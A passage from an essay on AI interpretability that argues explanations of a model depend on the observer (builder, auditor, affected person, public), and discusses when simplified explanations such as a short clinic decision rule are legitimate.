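The argument is convincing for the doctor and the patients. Pafla and colleagues limit it to everyday use of open-ended chatbots and accept that internal methods can help with auditing and debugging. So whether people can act on an abstraction depends on who they are. Descriptions of Claude's activations are useless to a nurse, but researchers used them to trace the model's unexpected Russian answers to faulty training data.

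Interventions also partly address the worry that researchers impose their own categories on a model. Researchers chose the labels "spider" and "ant" for two directions, but they didn't control how swapping the directions would change the model's answer, and it changed as expected from the labels. The worry remains for labels that haven't been tested this way, and for tested labels used in new contexts.

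An explanation can restore order without being true, which a purely practical standard would miss. Suppose a software fault had scrambled the numbers in the waiting room and the clerk sincerely but wrongly blamed a bus accident. The patients would still have sat down, but the fault might have kept sending urgent cases to the back of the queue until someone found the cause.

### Who is looking?

A depiction therefore needs a particular observer and purpose. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not account for expertise, and that the best explanation for a novice may not be the best for an expert. The table outlines how the needs of four kinds of observer may differ.

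| Observer | Main question | Useful depiction | Test of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | Which part causes this fault? | Features and activations, with the effects of changing them | A change to that part removes the fault |
| Auditor | Does the system do anything its maker has not disclosed? | Results from tests and internal methods that the auditor controls | The auditor finds faults planted for the test |
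| Affected person | Why did I get this decision, and what would change it? | The few facts that decided the case, with their effects | The person predicts the result of changing one fact |
| General public | What can this kind of system do, and where does it fail? | A simple diagram with examples of typical successes and errors | Readers predict which new tasks will go wrong |

A depiction that helps one observer can be useless to another. DECODE is for specialists who already know how a sparse autoencoder can go wrong, and its charts would not help a patient contest a decision. An auditor has reason to distrust even a clear picture supplied by the company, which could have manipulated it.

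### When is a simplification legitimate?

A complete list of weights is perfectly faithful, but people can't use it to predict what the system will do. A simpler depiction may lead to better predictions even though it matches the system less closely. Suppose a short rule with two facts matches a clinic system's yes-or-no decision for 92 patients in 100, and a full rule with a dozen facts matches it for 99. If staff apply the short rule correctly 95% of the time and the full one 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent of the rules' errors, they will predict about 88% of decisions with the short rule and 70% with the full one.

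*HIVE* made a simplification of this kind. The full ProtoTree system has 511 decision points and takes up to ten steps to reach a species, which overwhelmed people in early trials, so participants made only the last two decisions. Colin and colleagues object to simplifying explanations before comparing methods, because complexity is part of what makes a method hard to use. That is a good objection to a test of the original method, but it doesn't apply if people will actually see the simplified version, provided the test result describes that version.

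Whether a simplification is legitimate also depends on what it leaves out. "The output is 1 when exactly one input is on" omits both hidden units of the small network but gives the right output for every possible input, though an engineer who wants to change a weight needs more detail. "This classifier recognises wolves" is equally short, but it leads people to predict the wrong label for a husky on snow.

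The clinic's short rule is wrong for eight patients in 100. If those eight have little in common, the rule may be good enough to explain how the system usually works, as long as the clinic states how often the rule fails. If all eight are under 30, the rule will mislead young patients who rely on it, and the clinic should give them a different explanation.
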